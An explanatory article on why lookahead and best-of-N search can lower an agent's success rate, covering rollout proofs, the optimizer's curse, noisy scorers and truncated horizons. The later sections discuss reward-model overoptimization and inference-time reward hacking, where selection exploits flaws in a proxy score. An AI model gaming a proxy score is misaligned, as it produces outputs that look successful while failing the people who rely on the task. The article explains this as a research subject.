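# When Lookahead Search Lowers an Agent's Success Rate

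## What is lookahead, and why is it expected to help?

In lookahead search, a program simulates several possible actions before choosing one. It uses a model of its surroundings to predict where each action would lead some way into the future, scores the predicted outcomes, and takes the action with the best score. The idea goes back at least to Claude Shannon's 1950 article on programming a computer to play chess. Researchers now apply it to language-model agents that answer questions by searching documents, shop on websites or write code.

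Lookahead usually raises an agent's success rate, but in some tasks the same agent does better when it acts immediately on its first idea. This is puzzling, because there is a short and valid proof that lookahead cannot do harm. So when lookahead does harm, one of the proof's assumptions must be false.

### Agents, policies and rollouts

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game or a website. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and may give a reward, which is a number. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. In many tasks the agent can only succeed or fail. If such a task gives a reward of 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of success.

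A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. The base policy is the rule it uses when it does not look ahead. A backgammon program's base policy may be to choose the position that a small neural network rates highest among those it can reach with the current dice roll. A language-model agent's base policy is to take the action the model proposes.

Suppose the agent is about to act. One lookahead decision then runs as follows:

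1. The base policy proposes K candidate actions, and its own first choice is one of them.
2. For each candidate, the agent starts N rollouts from the current state. A rollout is a simulated continuation of the task that begins with the candidate and carries on by some policy, usually the base policy. It takes place in a simulator, which may be an exact copy of the environment or a learned model of it (a world model).
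3. Each rollout stops after H steps, or earlier if the task ends. H is the horizon, and a rollout that stops before the task is over is a truncated rollout.
4. Each rollout receives a score, either from the environment's reward or from a learned model that estimates how promising the last state is. The agent averages the N scores of each candidate.
5. The agent takes the candidate with the highest average. In the next state it begins again from the first step.

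*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used K = 5, N = 5 and H = 3 for small language-model agents in four of its six tasks. Each decision therefore took 25 rollouts and up to 75 simulated steps. The first step of each rollout was the candidate itself, and the same language model chose the other two.

These numbers are far smaller than those for an older backgammon program. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996, reposted 2025), Tesauro and Galperin used the same procedure without truncation, playing every simulated game to the end, which took about 25 to 30 steps on average. A player has around 20 legal moves in a typical position, and the candidates often differ in value by only about 0.01 points. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the program needs 10,000 or more rollouts per candidate to tell such moves apart. Even when the program dropped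 hopeless candidates early, choosing one real move took about a million decisions by the base policy, which they spread over a parallel supercomputer.

So many rollouts are needed because of noise, the random error in a score. Two rollouts of the same move can end differently because the dice fall differently. Averaging N rollouts reduces this error only by a factor of the square root of N, so a hundred times as many rollouts make the average ten times as precise. If a single game's result typically strays from its mean by about a point, averaging 10,000 games brings the error down to about 0.01. With five rollouts of a task that ends in 0 or 1, the typical error can be as high as 0.22. More rollouts don't reduce bias, the systematic error in a score, such as the error that loaded dice in the simulator would cause.

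Tesauro and Galperin's method is practical because it does not explore every line of play. With B options at each of D steps, an exhaustive search visits about B^D positions, while running N rollouts for each option takes about N × B × D steps. But a rollout only shows what happens if the agent keeps following its base policy, not what happens under the best play available.

### What counts as harm

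The lookahead gain is the success rate with lookahead at every step minus the success rate of the base policy. An agent that completes 40 of 100 episodes on its own and 55 with lookahead has a gain of 15 percentage points. The gain is negative when lookahead lowers the success rate, as it did by seven percentage points in one of Li and colleagues' six tasks.

A negative gain means that the agent would have succeeded more often without the simulator, even if simulation were free. Two milder outcomes are easy to confuse with it. If the base policy already picks the best action everywhere, perfect lookahead picks the same actions, so the gain is zero and the computation is wasted. The returns to more computation can also diminish while the gain stays positive. For example, going from 5 rollouts to 50 may add ten points to the success rate, while going from 50 to 500 adds only one.

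Measured gains are also uncertain. With 100 episodes for each policy and success rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a drop of a few points may be due to chance.

The gain is an average over whole episodes, so it can be substantial even if lookahead lowers the expected return in many of the states the agent visits. Li and colleagues therefore use a quantity for single states: the expected return if the agent lets lookahead choose the action in that state, minus the expected return if it takes the base action there. This difference can be positive early in an episode and negative later, or the reverse. A gate, which is a rule that decides at each step whether to look ahead, would have to estimate it.

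### Why lookahead should help

A policy that judges each action by how good it looks now can miss a larger reward later. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any task length of two steps or more, and any number M, there is an environment in which an agent that follows a step-by-step score earns nothing while the best path earns at least M. The action with the higher immediate score leads to a dead end, while the other action leads to the reward. They also show that in some environments of this kind, simulating one step ahead is enough to find the best path.

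Their experiments support this. Language-model agents had to answer questions by moving through a graph of linked facts, and agents without lookahead often chose a tempting wrong link at the first step. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the strategies with and without lookahead did equally well. When they forced the agents to take a tempting wrong link first, all the strategies failed. So most of the difference came from the first choice. The theorem, however, is an existence result, and it assumes that the agent knows the environment's true rules. It shows that lookahead can help enormously but doesn't rule out that it can hurt.

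*Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, a Markov chain with two states. From state 1, the chain stays with probability p and moves to state 2 with probability 1 − p. From state 2, it always returns to state 1. The task is to find the most probable sequence of ten moves starting in state 1. The base policy always picks the most likely next state. When p = 0.55, it stays in state 1 for all ten moves, a sequence with probability 0.55^10, or about 0.0025.

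Now suppose the agent looks ahead. If it stays and then follows the base policy, the sequence has probability 0.0025, as before. If it moves to state 2, returns, and then follows the base policy, the probability is 0.45 × 0.55^8, or about 0.0038, so it moves. Each time it is back in state 1, it makes the same comparison over the remaining moves and gets the same answer, so it alternates between the states. That sequence has probability 0.45^5, or about 0.018, which is seven times the base policy's result and the best possible. The agent improved one choice at a time, always assuming it would follow the base policy afterwards, and never simulated the alternating sequence as a whole.

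The general argument has the same shape. Write V(s) for the base policy's expected return from state s to the end of the episode, and Q(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the base policy from then on. If b is the base action, then Q(s, b) = V(s), because taking the base action and carrying on with the base policy is just following the base policy. Now assume that the scores equal Q exactly and that b is among the candidates. The agent takes the candidate a* with the highest score, so

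Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, b) = V(s).

This covers one step of lookahead followed by the base policy. The agent will look ahead at the later steps too, so write W(s) for its expected return when it does so at every step, and work backwards from the end of the episode. At the end nothing remains to be decided, and W = V. Suppose W ≥ V holds in every state one step later. Then, with r for the immediate reward and s′ for the next state,

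W(s) = E[r + W(s′)] ≥ E[r + V(s′)] = Q(s, a*) ≥ V(s),

where E stands for the average over what may happen after a*. So W ≥ V holds one step earlier as well, and by repetition it holds at the start. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this means that the lookahead gain cannot be negative.

Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this induction in terms of costs, for a team of agents that choose one after another. The result also holds for a base policy that samples its actions, as a language model does, provided the action it would have taken is among the candidates. The best candidate is then at least as good as the sampled action every time, and therefore on average.

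The proof doesn't establish how much improvement to expect. Tesauro and Galperin noted this and were surprised by the size of the improvement they found. They tested their players on about 800 backgammon positions and measured how many points each player's choices lost on average compared with the best move.

| Base policy | Rollouts | Points lost per move, base policy | Points lost per move, with lookahead | Error cut by a factor of |
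|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | to the end of the game | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Simple network | to the end of the game | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Simple network with extra features | to the end of the game | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | truncated after 11 steps | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 |
| Network with 80 hidden units | truncated after 7 steps | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 |

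Lookahead improved even random play. Without it, the simple network in the second row lost to TD-Gammon, then an advanced program, by about half a point a game, but it roughly drew level when it used rollouts. The last row is somewhat suspect, as the authors say, because the network being tested had also produced the data for grading the moves. Still, the pattern is strong. Backgammon is close to an ideal case for lookahead because the rules are known exactly, the dice are easy to simulate, and the final result is what the player cares about.

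### What errors do to the guarantee

Real scores are not exact. Suppose that every score lies within e of the true value Q. In the worst case the score of the chosen action a* is too high by e and the score of the base action b is too low by e. The agent only knows that a* scored at least as well as b, so

Q(s, a*) ≥ score(a*) − e ≥ score(b) − e ≥ Q(s, b) − 2e.

A single choice can therefore be up to 2e worse than the base action. Using this bound in the induction instead of the exact inequality adds 2e per step, so the agent can lose up to 2eT over an episode of T steps. *Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) derives a similar bound for controllers that choose actions by estimated long-run cost. It compares the controller with the best possible policy and discounts later costs by a factor of γ per step, which gives a total loss of at most 2e/(1 − γ).

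The bound is loose in most cases, but the loss reaches it in a simple task where each base action adds 2e to the final probability of success and the alternative adds nothing. If the base action's score is e too low and the alternative's is e too high, the two actions tie, and an agent that breaks ties in favor of the alternative loses 2e at every step. With e = 0.01 and 20 steps, it loses 40 percentage points. With e = 0.05, the bound reaches 100 points at ten steps, so it no longer rules out any loss.

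Only differences between scores affect the agent's choice, so an error that raises every candidate's score equally changes no decision. And if the base action is better than every alternative by more than 2e, scoring errors cannot make the agent choose a different one. Errors can change the choice when actions are nearly tied. Each such mistake does little harm, but the harm can add up over a long episode.

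So the guarantee that lookahead does no harm depends on a number of conditions, and each of them can fail on its own:

- The simulator must be exact. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) makes the point explicitly: the improvement property needs perfect knowledge of how the system moves from one state to the next.
- The returns must be complete. Either the rollouts run to the end of the episode, or something has to stand in for the part after the cut. *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (2020) treats the second option and recovers the guarantee when the stand-in equals the base policy's true value at the cut-off. Tesauro and Galperin used a neural network's estimate there, which they presumed to be biased, and judged the damage fairly small in at least some cases.
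- The scores must be accurate, which takes enough rollouts to average out the noise and a scoring rule without bias.
- The score must measure success. The proof shows that the agent gets more of whatever it scores. If that is points for apparent progress, it will collect more points, and it may finish the task less often.

The induction also assumes that the base policy is a single rule that behaves the same way in a simulated state as in the real one. Some planning heuristics don't meet this condition. They draw up a whole plan from wherever they start, and restarting one step later can produce a worse plan than the one they already had. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) notes that it is easy to construct examples in which rollout then ends with a worse solution than the heuristic alone. A language-model agent could have the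 same problem if its simulated copies start without the notes and earlier messages that the live agent has in its context.

### Can a computation have negative value?

A second argument for lookahead comes from decision theory, and it seems more general because it is not stated in terms of rollouts. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of when a program should keep computing and when it should act. They defined a value for each computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation, with stopping valued at zero.

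Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990, reposted 2013), writes out the benefit for a game program that considers a closer look at one of its second-choice moves. Let α be the estimated value of the current best move, and let p(x) be the probability density that the other move will have the estimate x after the closer look. The expected benefit is

∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, taken over all x above α.

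Values of x below α are left out of the calculation because the program would then play the move it already rated best. Suppose the current best move is worth 0.5, and a closer look will raise the other move to 0.7 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leave it below 0.5. The expected benefit of looking is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the time spent is worth 0.02, the program should look; if it is worth 0.10, it should move. The net value of looking can therefore be negative, but only because the value of the time is subtracted. In Othello, Russell's program used this rule and won six of eight games against a standard search to depth six, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million.

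The principle behind the formula is older. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, and the proof takes two sentences. Take the option that looked best before the evidence came in: whatever the evidence turns out to be, the option that looks best afterwards is, given that evidence, at least as good. Average over all the possible results and the inequality survives. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) states it for any piece of information I and any set of choices x with utility U(x):

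E[ max over x of E(U(x) | I) ] ≥ max over x of E(U(x)).

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats each simulated rollout as evidence about how good an action is. After simulating, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given all the evidence. The paper also shows that if an agent weighs costs correctly, its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For example, if perfect information would add 0.1 to the probability of success and each rollout costs 0.001 on the same scale, the agent runs at most 100 rollouts on average.

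An agent that follows the five-step procedure instead takes the action with the highest average score, and an average score is not an expected utility given the evidence. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the agent knows nothing about an action in advance, and the action succeeds in all five of its simulations. Its average score is 1, but its expected success rate is 6/7, because a mediocre action could also succeed five times by luck. If the agent had known beforehand that the action rarely works, the expected rate would be lower still.

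For example, suppose the base action succeeds with probability 0.6 and the only alternative with probability 0.5. The agent runs one complete, unbiased rollout of each and switches to the alternative only if that rollout succeeds and the base action's fails, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Each switch lowers the chance of success by 0.1, so the agent's overall success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.58, and the rollouts also take time. An agent that already had good reason to think the base action better would not switch because of a single pair of rollouts. Its success rate would stay at 0.60, so it would gain nothing from running them.

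Li and colleagues draw the same contrast. In the classical theory, as they present it, the agent compares the action that lookahead recommends with the base action and keeps the better one, so the value of lookahead cannot be negative. In their own agents, the lookahead score alone determines the action, and no later step can overrule it. The value of lookahead is then the recommended action's expected return minus the base action's, which can be positive or negative.

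Their diagnosis seems right, though the talk of ignoring a result can mislead, because the classical agent does not veto results after the fact. It gives each simulation the weight its prior beliefs warrant, which may be close to zero for a poor simulation. The score-following agent does no such weighting. Their version of the classical formula also assumes that the agent always gets the truly better action, a stronger assumption than Good, Russell or Wefald needed. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) arrives at a similar condition for a cautious agent that cannot settle on a single probability for each event. Free information can harm such an agent if it has to act on the signal, but the paper proves that the information's value cannot be negative when policies that disregard the signal remain available.

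*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions for the classical guarantee. One is that the agent's choice must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, which can fail in games against other players. More relevant here, Good's proof calculates averages using the agent's own probabilities. An agent that is badly wrong about how reliable its simulator is will expect to gain from every rollout, but the rollouts can still leave it worse off.

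## How can choosing the highest score lead to a worse action?

Suppose the simulator is exact, every rollout runs to the end of the task, and the score is whether the task succeeded. The only error left is noise, which averages out to zero for every action. Even so, the score of the top-scoring action is too high on average. Whether that action is also a poor choice depends on what the agent would have done without looking ahead.

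### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An option scores highest partly because of its worth and partly because its error happened to be high, so the top option's error tends to be above average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A decision-maker who believes the winning estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

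The inflation grows slowly with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the highest of five estimates is too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average, the highest of thirty by 2.04, and the highest of a hundred by 2.51. For N options, the average is never more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to analyze the choice among N sampled responses.

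The errors don't have to be random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) studies a training method that repeatedly takes the maximum over a program's own value estimates. It considers m equally good actions whose estimation errors average to zero across the actions but are not all zero. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For five actions and C = 1, that is at least 0.5.

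An estimate can be inflated without making the choice worse. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation error in their original paper, consider three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The winner's estimate is most inflated when the options are closest in value, which is also when a wrong choice does the least harm. When all three are equally good, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations of the noise too high, but no choice can be wrong. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the estimate is 0.54 standard deviations too high and the best option wins 73% of the time. When they are two apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

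An agent could remove the inflation by rolling out the winning action again and averaging only the new results. This would give it an unbiased estimate but wouldn't change which action it chose. Smith and Winkler instead propose pulling each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, and pulling harder when the estimate is noisier. If the agent expected the same of every option and the scores are equally noisy, this shrinks all the estimates in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. It can change the decision only if the agent had reason to expect more of one option or to trust one score more than another, and a good base policy gives it such a reason.

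### Five actions and five rollouts

An agent might have five candidate actions, one of which leads to success with probability 0.5 and the other four with probability 0.3 each. The agent runs five complete rollouts of each action, takes the one with the most successes, and breaks ties at random. Li and colleagues mostly used the same numbers, but with truncated rollouts.

The agent's chance of picking the good action depends on how many of that action's five rollouts succeed. If three succeed, the good action wins outright when all four bad actions succeed fewer than three times. Each bad action does so with probability 0.837, so all four do with probability 0.837^4, or 0.49. The good action also wins its share of the ties, which adds 0.18 and brings the total to 0.67. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

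| Successes of the good action | Probability of this result | Chance that it then wins | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.239 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.672 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.936 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.995 | 0.031 |

The products add up to 0.466, so lookahead picks the good action about 47% of the time. The expected success rate is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.466, or about 0.39.

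A base policy that picks among the five actions at random finds the good one 20% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.34. Lookahead raises this by five percentage points. A base policy that finds the good action 60% of the time succeeds with probability 0.42, and lookahead lowers this by nearly three points. The simulator, the noise and the winner's inflated score are the same in both cases. Lookahead breaks even when the base policy finds the good action 47% of the time.

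More rollouts move the break-even point up:

| Rollouts per action | Good action picked | Winner's average score | Winner's true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 47% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 59% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Even with ten rollouts per action, search does slightly worse than an agent that is right 60% of the time on its own. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, search would lower accuracy with 20 rollouts per action and raise it with 50. Search also becomes less accurate as the number of bad candidates grows. With nine bad actions instead of four, search using five rollouts per action picks the good one only 32% of the time.

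As in the earlier two-action example, the loss comes from ignoring the information in the base policy's choice. Suppose the agent took into account that the base policy was right 60% of the time and otherwise equally likely to choose any of the bad actions. It would then keep the base policy's action unless another action had at least three more successes. With this rule, it would choose the good action about 63% of the time, slightly more often than the base policy and much more often than if it used the scores alone.

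### How large a pool can a noisy score handle?

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) study how many candidates an agent can compare before adding more does harm. They use beam search, in which a language model builds an answer one reasoning step at a time and keeps the k partial answers with the highest scores. Each of these gets k possible next steps, which makes n = k² candidates. Beam search doesn't simulate the future, but it has the same problem as lookahead search because both pick from the top of a list of noisy scores.

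In their model, each candidate's score is its true quality plus noise:

R = μ + ε,

where ε follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate. One candidate is right, and its quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by a gap Δ. The right candidate gets a single draw of the noise, so its score is correct on average. The best-scoring wrong candidate is the maximum of n − 1 draws, and its score is too high by a bias term of about

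B = σ √(2 ln(n − 1)).

Dalal and colleagues argue that search stops helping when this bias is as large as the gap. Setting B = Δ and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

The largest useful pool is 2.6 candidates if the gap equals the noise, 8.4 if the gap is twice the noise, and 91 if it is three times the noise. The useful beam width is the square root of the pool size, rounded down. According to the formula, a slightly better scorer should therefore help far more than a wider search.

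The approximation is rough for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, the simple bias term is 2.33σ, while the true average is 1.74σ. The paper also uses a more exact version of the bias to calculate an upper bound on the probability that a wrong candidate outscores the right one, but this bound is loose. For 16 candidates and a gap of three times the noise, the bound is 57%, while the actual rate under the model's assumptions is 13%.

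The experiment used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, which covers ten subjects in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered them at beam widths from 1 to 4. At width 1, the model samples one step after another, with no selection. The experiment used two scorers. One was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model that wrote it, with more probable text scoring higher. The other was a separate model trained to estimate the probability that a reasoning step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with standard errors across subjects and repeated runs.

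| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained scorer, width 1 | Trained scorer, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 1.5 | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 3.4 | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

With perplexity, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral 3.9, while Qwen stayed level. With the trained scorer, all three gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. If the two widths are treated as independent samples, Llama's loss is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's about 1.25, so either could be chance. The difference between the scorers is less likely to be chance. At width 4, the trained scorer beat perplexity by 11 points for Llama and almost 13 for Mistral, each more than 2.5 standard errors.

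Dalal and colleagues conclude that the largest useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the trained scorer. They inferred these widths from the results and did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer, so the experiment agrees with the formula but does not really test it. They also did not observe the trained scorer's gains turn into losses at a larger width. At width 4, one run on one subject already took about a week on a single graphics processor.

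### What equal noise cannot do

A more serious problem with the explanation is that if the noise is independent and equally large for every candidate, picking the highest score can't be worse on average than picking at random from the same pool.

The proof compares a better candidate with a worse one. Whenever the worse one wins, swapping their two errors would make the better one win, because it would then have the error that was enough for the worse one. The swapped case is just as likely as the original, since both errors come from the same distribution. The better candidate therefore wins at least as often as the worse one. This holds for every such pair, so the winner's average quality is at least the average of the pool, which is what a random draw achieves.

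The shape of the noise doesn't matter. Pass-or-fail rollouts meet the condition only approximately, because their spread depends on the success probability. The conclusion still holds for them when every candidate gets the same number of complete rollouts, since a higher success probability raises the chance of reaching any given number of successes.

This matters for Dalal and colleagues' losses because their baseline is a random draw. At width 1, the model samples one next step at the same temperature it uses for the candidates in wider beams. Under the paper's own assumptions about noise, choosing among several such steps should do at least as well as a random draw at each selection.

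The formula sets its limit where the average score of the best-scoring wrong candidate equals that of the right one. With the exact bias, the right candidate scores highest roughly half the time at that limit. Beyond it, choosing the highest score can still beat a random draw, which finds the one right candidate among n only 1/n of the time. For example, when the gap equals the noise, the formula allows 2.6 candidates. In a pool of 16, the right candidate still scores highest 26% of the time, against 6% for a random draw. The five-action example is also beyond the limit, and there choosing the highest score succeeds more than twice as often as a random draw.

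Dalal and colleagues correctly say that search is hardest when the pool has only one right candidate. In that case, the baseline also gets worse as the pool grows. A real model that is right 60% of the time would typically put nine or ten right candidates in a pool of 16.

When lookahead does worse than the base policy, at least one of three things must be true: the base policy is better than a random draw from the candidates, the noise is unequal or correlated in a way that favors worse candidates, or the scores are biased. The first was true in the five-action example. Unequal noise can make choosing the highest score worse than choosing at random. Suppose the base action is worth 0.5 and four alternatives are worth 0.4 each. If all five scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the base action scores highest 29% of the time. If its score is instead always exactly 0.5,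 it scores highest only 16% of the time, less than the 20% chance of picking it at random, because at least one of the four noisy alternatives usually exceeds 0.5. *ADDQ* (2025) describes the same danger in training, where a program can rate the worse action higher if that action's rewards vary much more.

### When a larger pool is worse than a smaller one

A search can beat a random choice and still get worse as it considers more candidates. The best-known case is reward-model overoptimization, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured in 2022. They used an imperfect reward model, a model trained to score a language model's responses, to pick the best of N responses. As N grew, the true quality of the chosen response rose at first and then fell. Dalal and colleagues treat this as a one-step case of their own theory, and the N at which true quality peaks as the largest useful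 pool.

Equal normal noise cannot produce this pattern either, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove. Sort the candidates by score and let Q(u) be the average true quality of those at score percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the winner among N candidates is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts toward the highest scores. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. V(N) can therefore fall only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring candidates are worse than lower-scoring ones over some range. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the best pool size by looking for the N at which the derivative of the same expression is zero.

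Whether Q turns down depends on how common very large errors are. Under normally distributed noise, they are so rare that a very high score is good evidence of high quality, and V(N) never falls. With heavier-tailed noise, an extreme score may be almost as likely for a poor candidate as for a good one. As the pool grows, the winner's quality then falls back toward that of a random draw, but not below it as long as the noise is equal across candidates. Gui and colleagues simulated pools of up to 512 candidates and found that quality rose and then fell for each of the heaviest-tailed noise distributions they tried.

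Making the noise larger for worse candidates lowered the results below those of a random draw. In one failing case, the score still put pairs of candidates in the right order 83% of the time. A scorer can be accurate on average but fail on the few candidates that a large search selects.

### Which explanation fits the measured losses?

One robot experiment comes close to testing the effect of noise alone. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose N short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted five control steps of each and scored them for safety and progress. They then added independent normal errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, to the predicted object positions, but left the simulated world in which the robot acted unchanged.

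Across 60 tasks, the robot completed 43.8% safely when it took a single proposal and 44.5% when it picked the best of 75 by the noisy score. With accurate predictions, the figure was 49.8%. The noise removed nearly all the benefit of the search but didn't push the result below the baseline, as expected from the swapping argument when noise is equal. The scores also show the optimizer's curse, since the selected movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 but scored 0.020 when the researchers evaluated them without the errors.

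Success rates did fall on some individual tasks. When handing over a soda can, the robot succeeded in five of ten episodes with 5 candidates and in one of ten with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out such cases after seeing the results, and ten episodes is a small sample. The comparison is also between a larger and a smaller pool of candidates, so the drop is closer to overoptimization than to a loss against the base policy.

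For Dalal and colleagues' language models, the design rules out a better-than-random baseline as an explanation, which leaves chance, unequal noise and bias. Bias is the most plausible explanation. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to the model, and a wrong step can be very predictable. Scoring the same text again gives the same number, so the error does not average out.

The paper's case study does not establish why Mistral did worse with a wider search. On biology questions, Mistral scored 63.0% at width 1 and 59.7% at width 4. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, which Dalal and colleagues describe as nearly random selection. But nearly random selection would leave accuracy about the same, as happened with Qwen, rather than lower it. They also examined 25 questions that Mistral got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4, and found that the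 wrong answers had higher scores. However, a search for high scores will usually find higher ones whether or not they are accurate, and this sample excludes the questions that Mistral got right only with the wider search.

Gui and colleagues analyzed reward-model data that give clearer evidence of losses against a random draw. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of responses by score were less often correct than the average response. For three of these reward models, the chosen program was less often correct with every increase in the pool. Picking the best-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points for two of them and by 8 for the third. Equal, independent noise cannot cause this, and neither can a strong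 base policy, because the baseline was a random draw. The scoring errors must have depended on the programs themselves, though losses of this kind were rare.

In Atari games, the base policy is also strong and the errors are also unequal. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) took agents that already played at a superhuman level and let them search ahead with an exact copy of the game. The agent's own neural network estimated the value of the rest of the game from the point where the search stopped. Scores fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and they fell most when the search looked only one step ahead.

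The searching agent chose the same action as the original agent in 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite. Breakout has four actions and Frostbite has 18, so a random choice would have matched 25% and about 6% of the time. If the trained agent's action is usually the best one, equally noisy estimates for all actions cannot make the search choose it less often than a random choice would. Hallak and colleagues found that the estimates were less reliable for actions the agent would not normally take. On a common measure of inconsistency between successive value estimates, their errors were 1.5 times as large in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite.

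This happens because a well-trained agent rarely tries those actions, so its network has seen few of the states they lead to. In their mathematical model, Hallak and colleagues treat the resulting errors as unbiased noise with a larger spread, but their example from Breakout looks more like bias. The ball is falling and the paddle should go left, but the search sends it right. The network correctly gives a low value to the state after moving left, because the agent is about to lose the ball, but it overrates the unfamiliar states after the other moves. With an exact simulator and a fixed network, repeating the search would produce the same mistake.

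## What is lost when rollouts stop early or the score measures the wrong thing?

Rollouts give biased scores if they stop too early, if they follow a weak policy, or if the score measures something other than success. Running more rollouts can then make the agent choose the wrong action more often, because it produces a more precise average of the wrong quantity.

### Rewards beyond the horizon

The expected return of an action a has a part that a rollout of H steps can reach and a part that it can't:

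Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + … + r_H] + E[V(s_H)].

Here r₁ to r_H are the rewards during the rollout, s_H is the state where it stops, and V is again the base policy's expected return. A truncated rollout with no estimate of V measures only the rewards up to s_H. This does no harm if the expected return from s_H onwards is the same for every candidate action, but it favours the wrong action when the one that looks better within the horizon loses more than that advantage afterwards.

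Suppose action A earns a reward of 0.2 within the rollout horizon and 0.3 after it, while action B earns 0.1 and then 0.6. B is better by 0.2 in total, but rollouts that stop at the horizon favor A by 0.1. Choosing at random would earn 0.60 on average. If each rollout's score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, an agent that runs five rollouts per action picks A 70% of the time and earns 0.56 on average. With 50 rollouts per action, it picks A 95% of the time and earns 0.51 on average.

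Wang and colleagues prove how large the loss from truncation can become. They construct an environment in which an episode of T steps consists of segments of H + 1 steps each. At the start of a segment, the agent chooses between a good action and a decoy. Both lead through H steps without any reward. On the next step, the good path pays R and the decoy path pays nothing, and both paths continue to the next segment. An agent that looks H steps ahead sees zero for both actions. It breaks the tie with a step-by-step score, which the construction sets to prefer the decoy. The agent therefore earns nothing, and compared with the best policy it loses

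R × ⌊(T − 1)/(H + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In an episode of 31 steps, an agent with H = 3 misses seven rewards, and one with H = 9 misses three. Even with H = 29 it misses one. The proof uses a different environment for each H, always with the reward one step beyond the horizon, so the formula doesn't describe how the loss would shrink in a fixed task.

The theorem measures the loss against the best policy. An agent that follows the step-by-step score without looking ahead also takes every decoy and earns nothing, so the lookahead gain in this environment is zero. The gain becomes negative if the decoy gives an immediate reward of 0.01R and the base policy has learned to take the good action. With T = 31 and H = 3, the base policy then earns 7R. In every segment, the agent with lookahead compares 0.01R for the decoy with zero for the good action and takes the decoy, so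 it earns 0.07R in total.

### A crafting task with ten steps left

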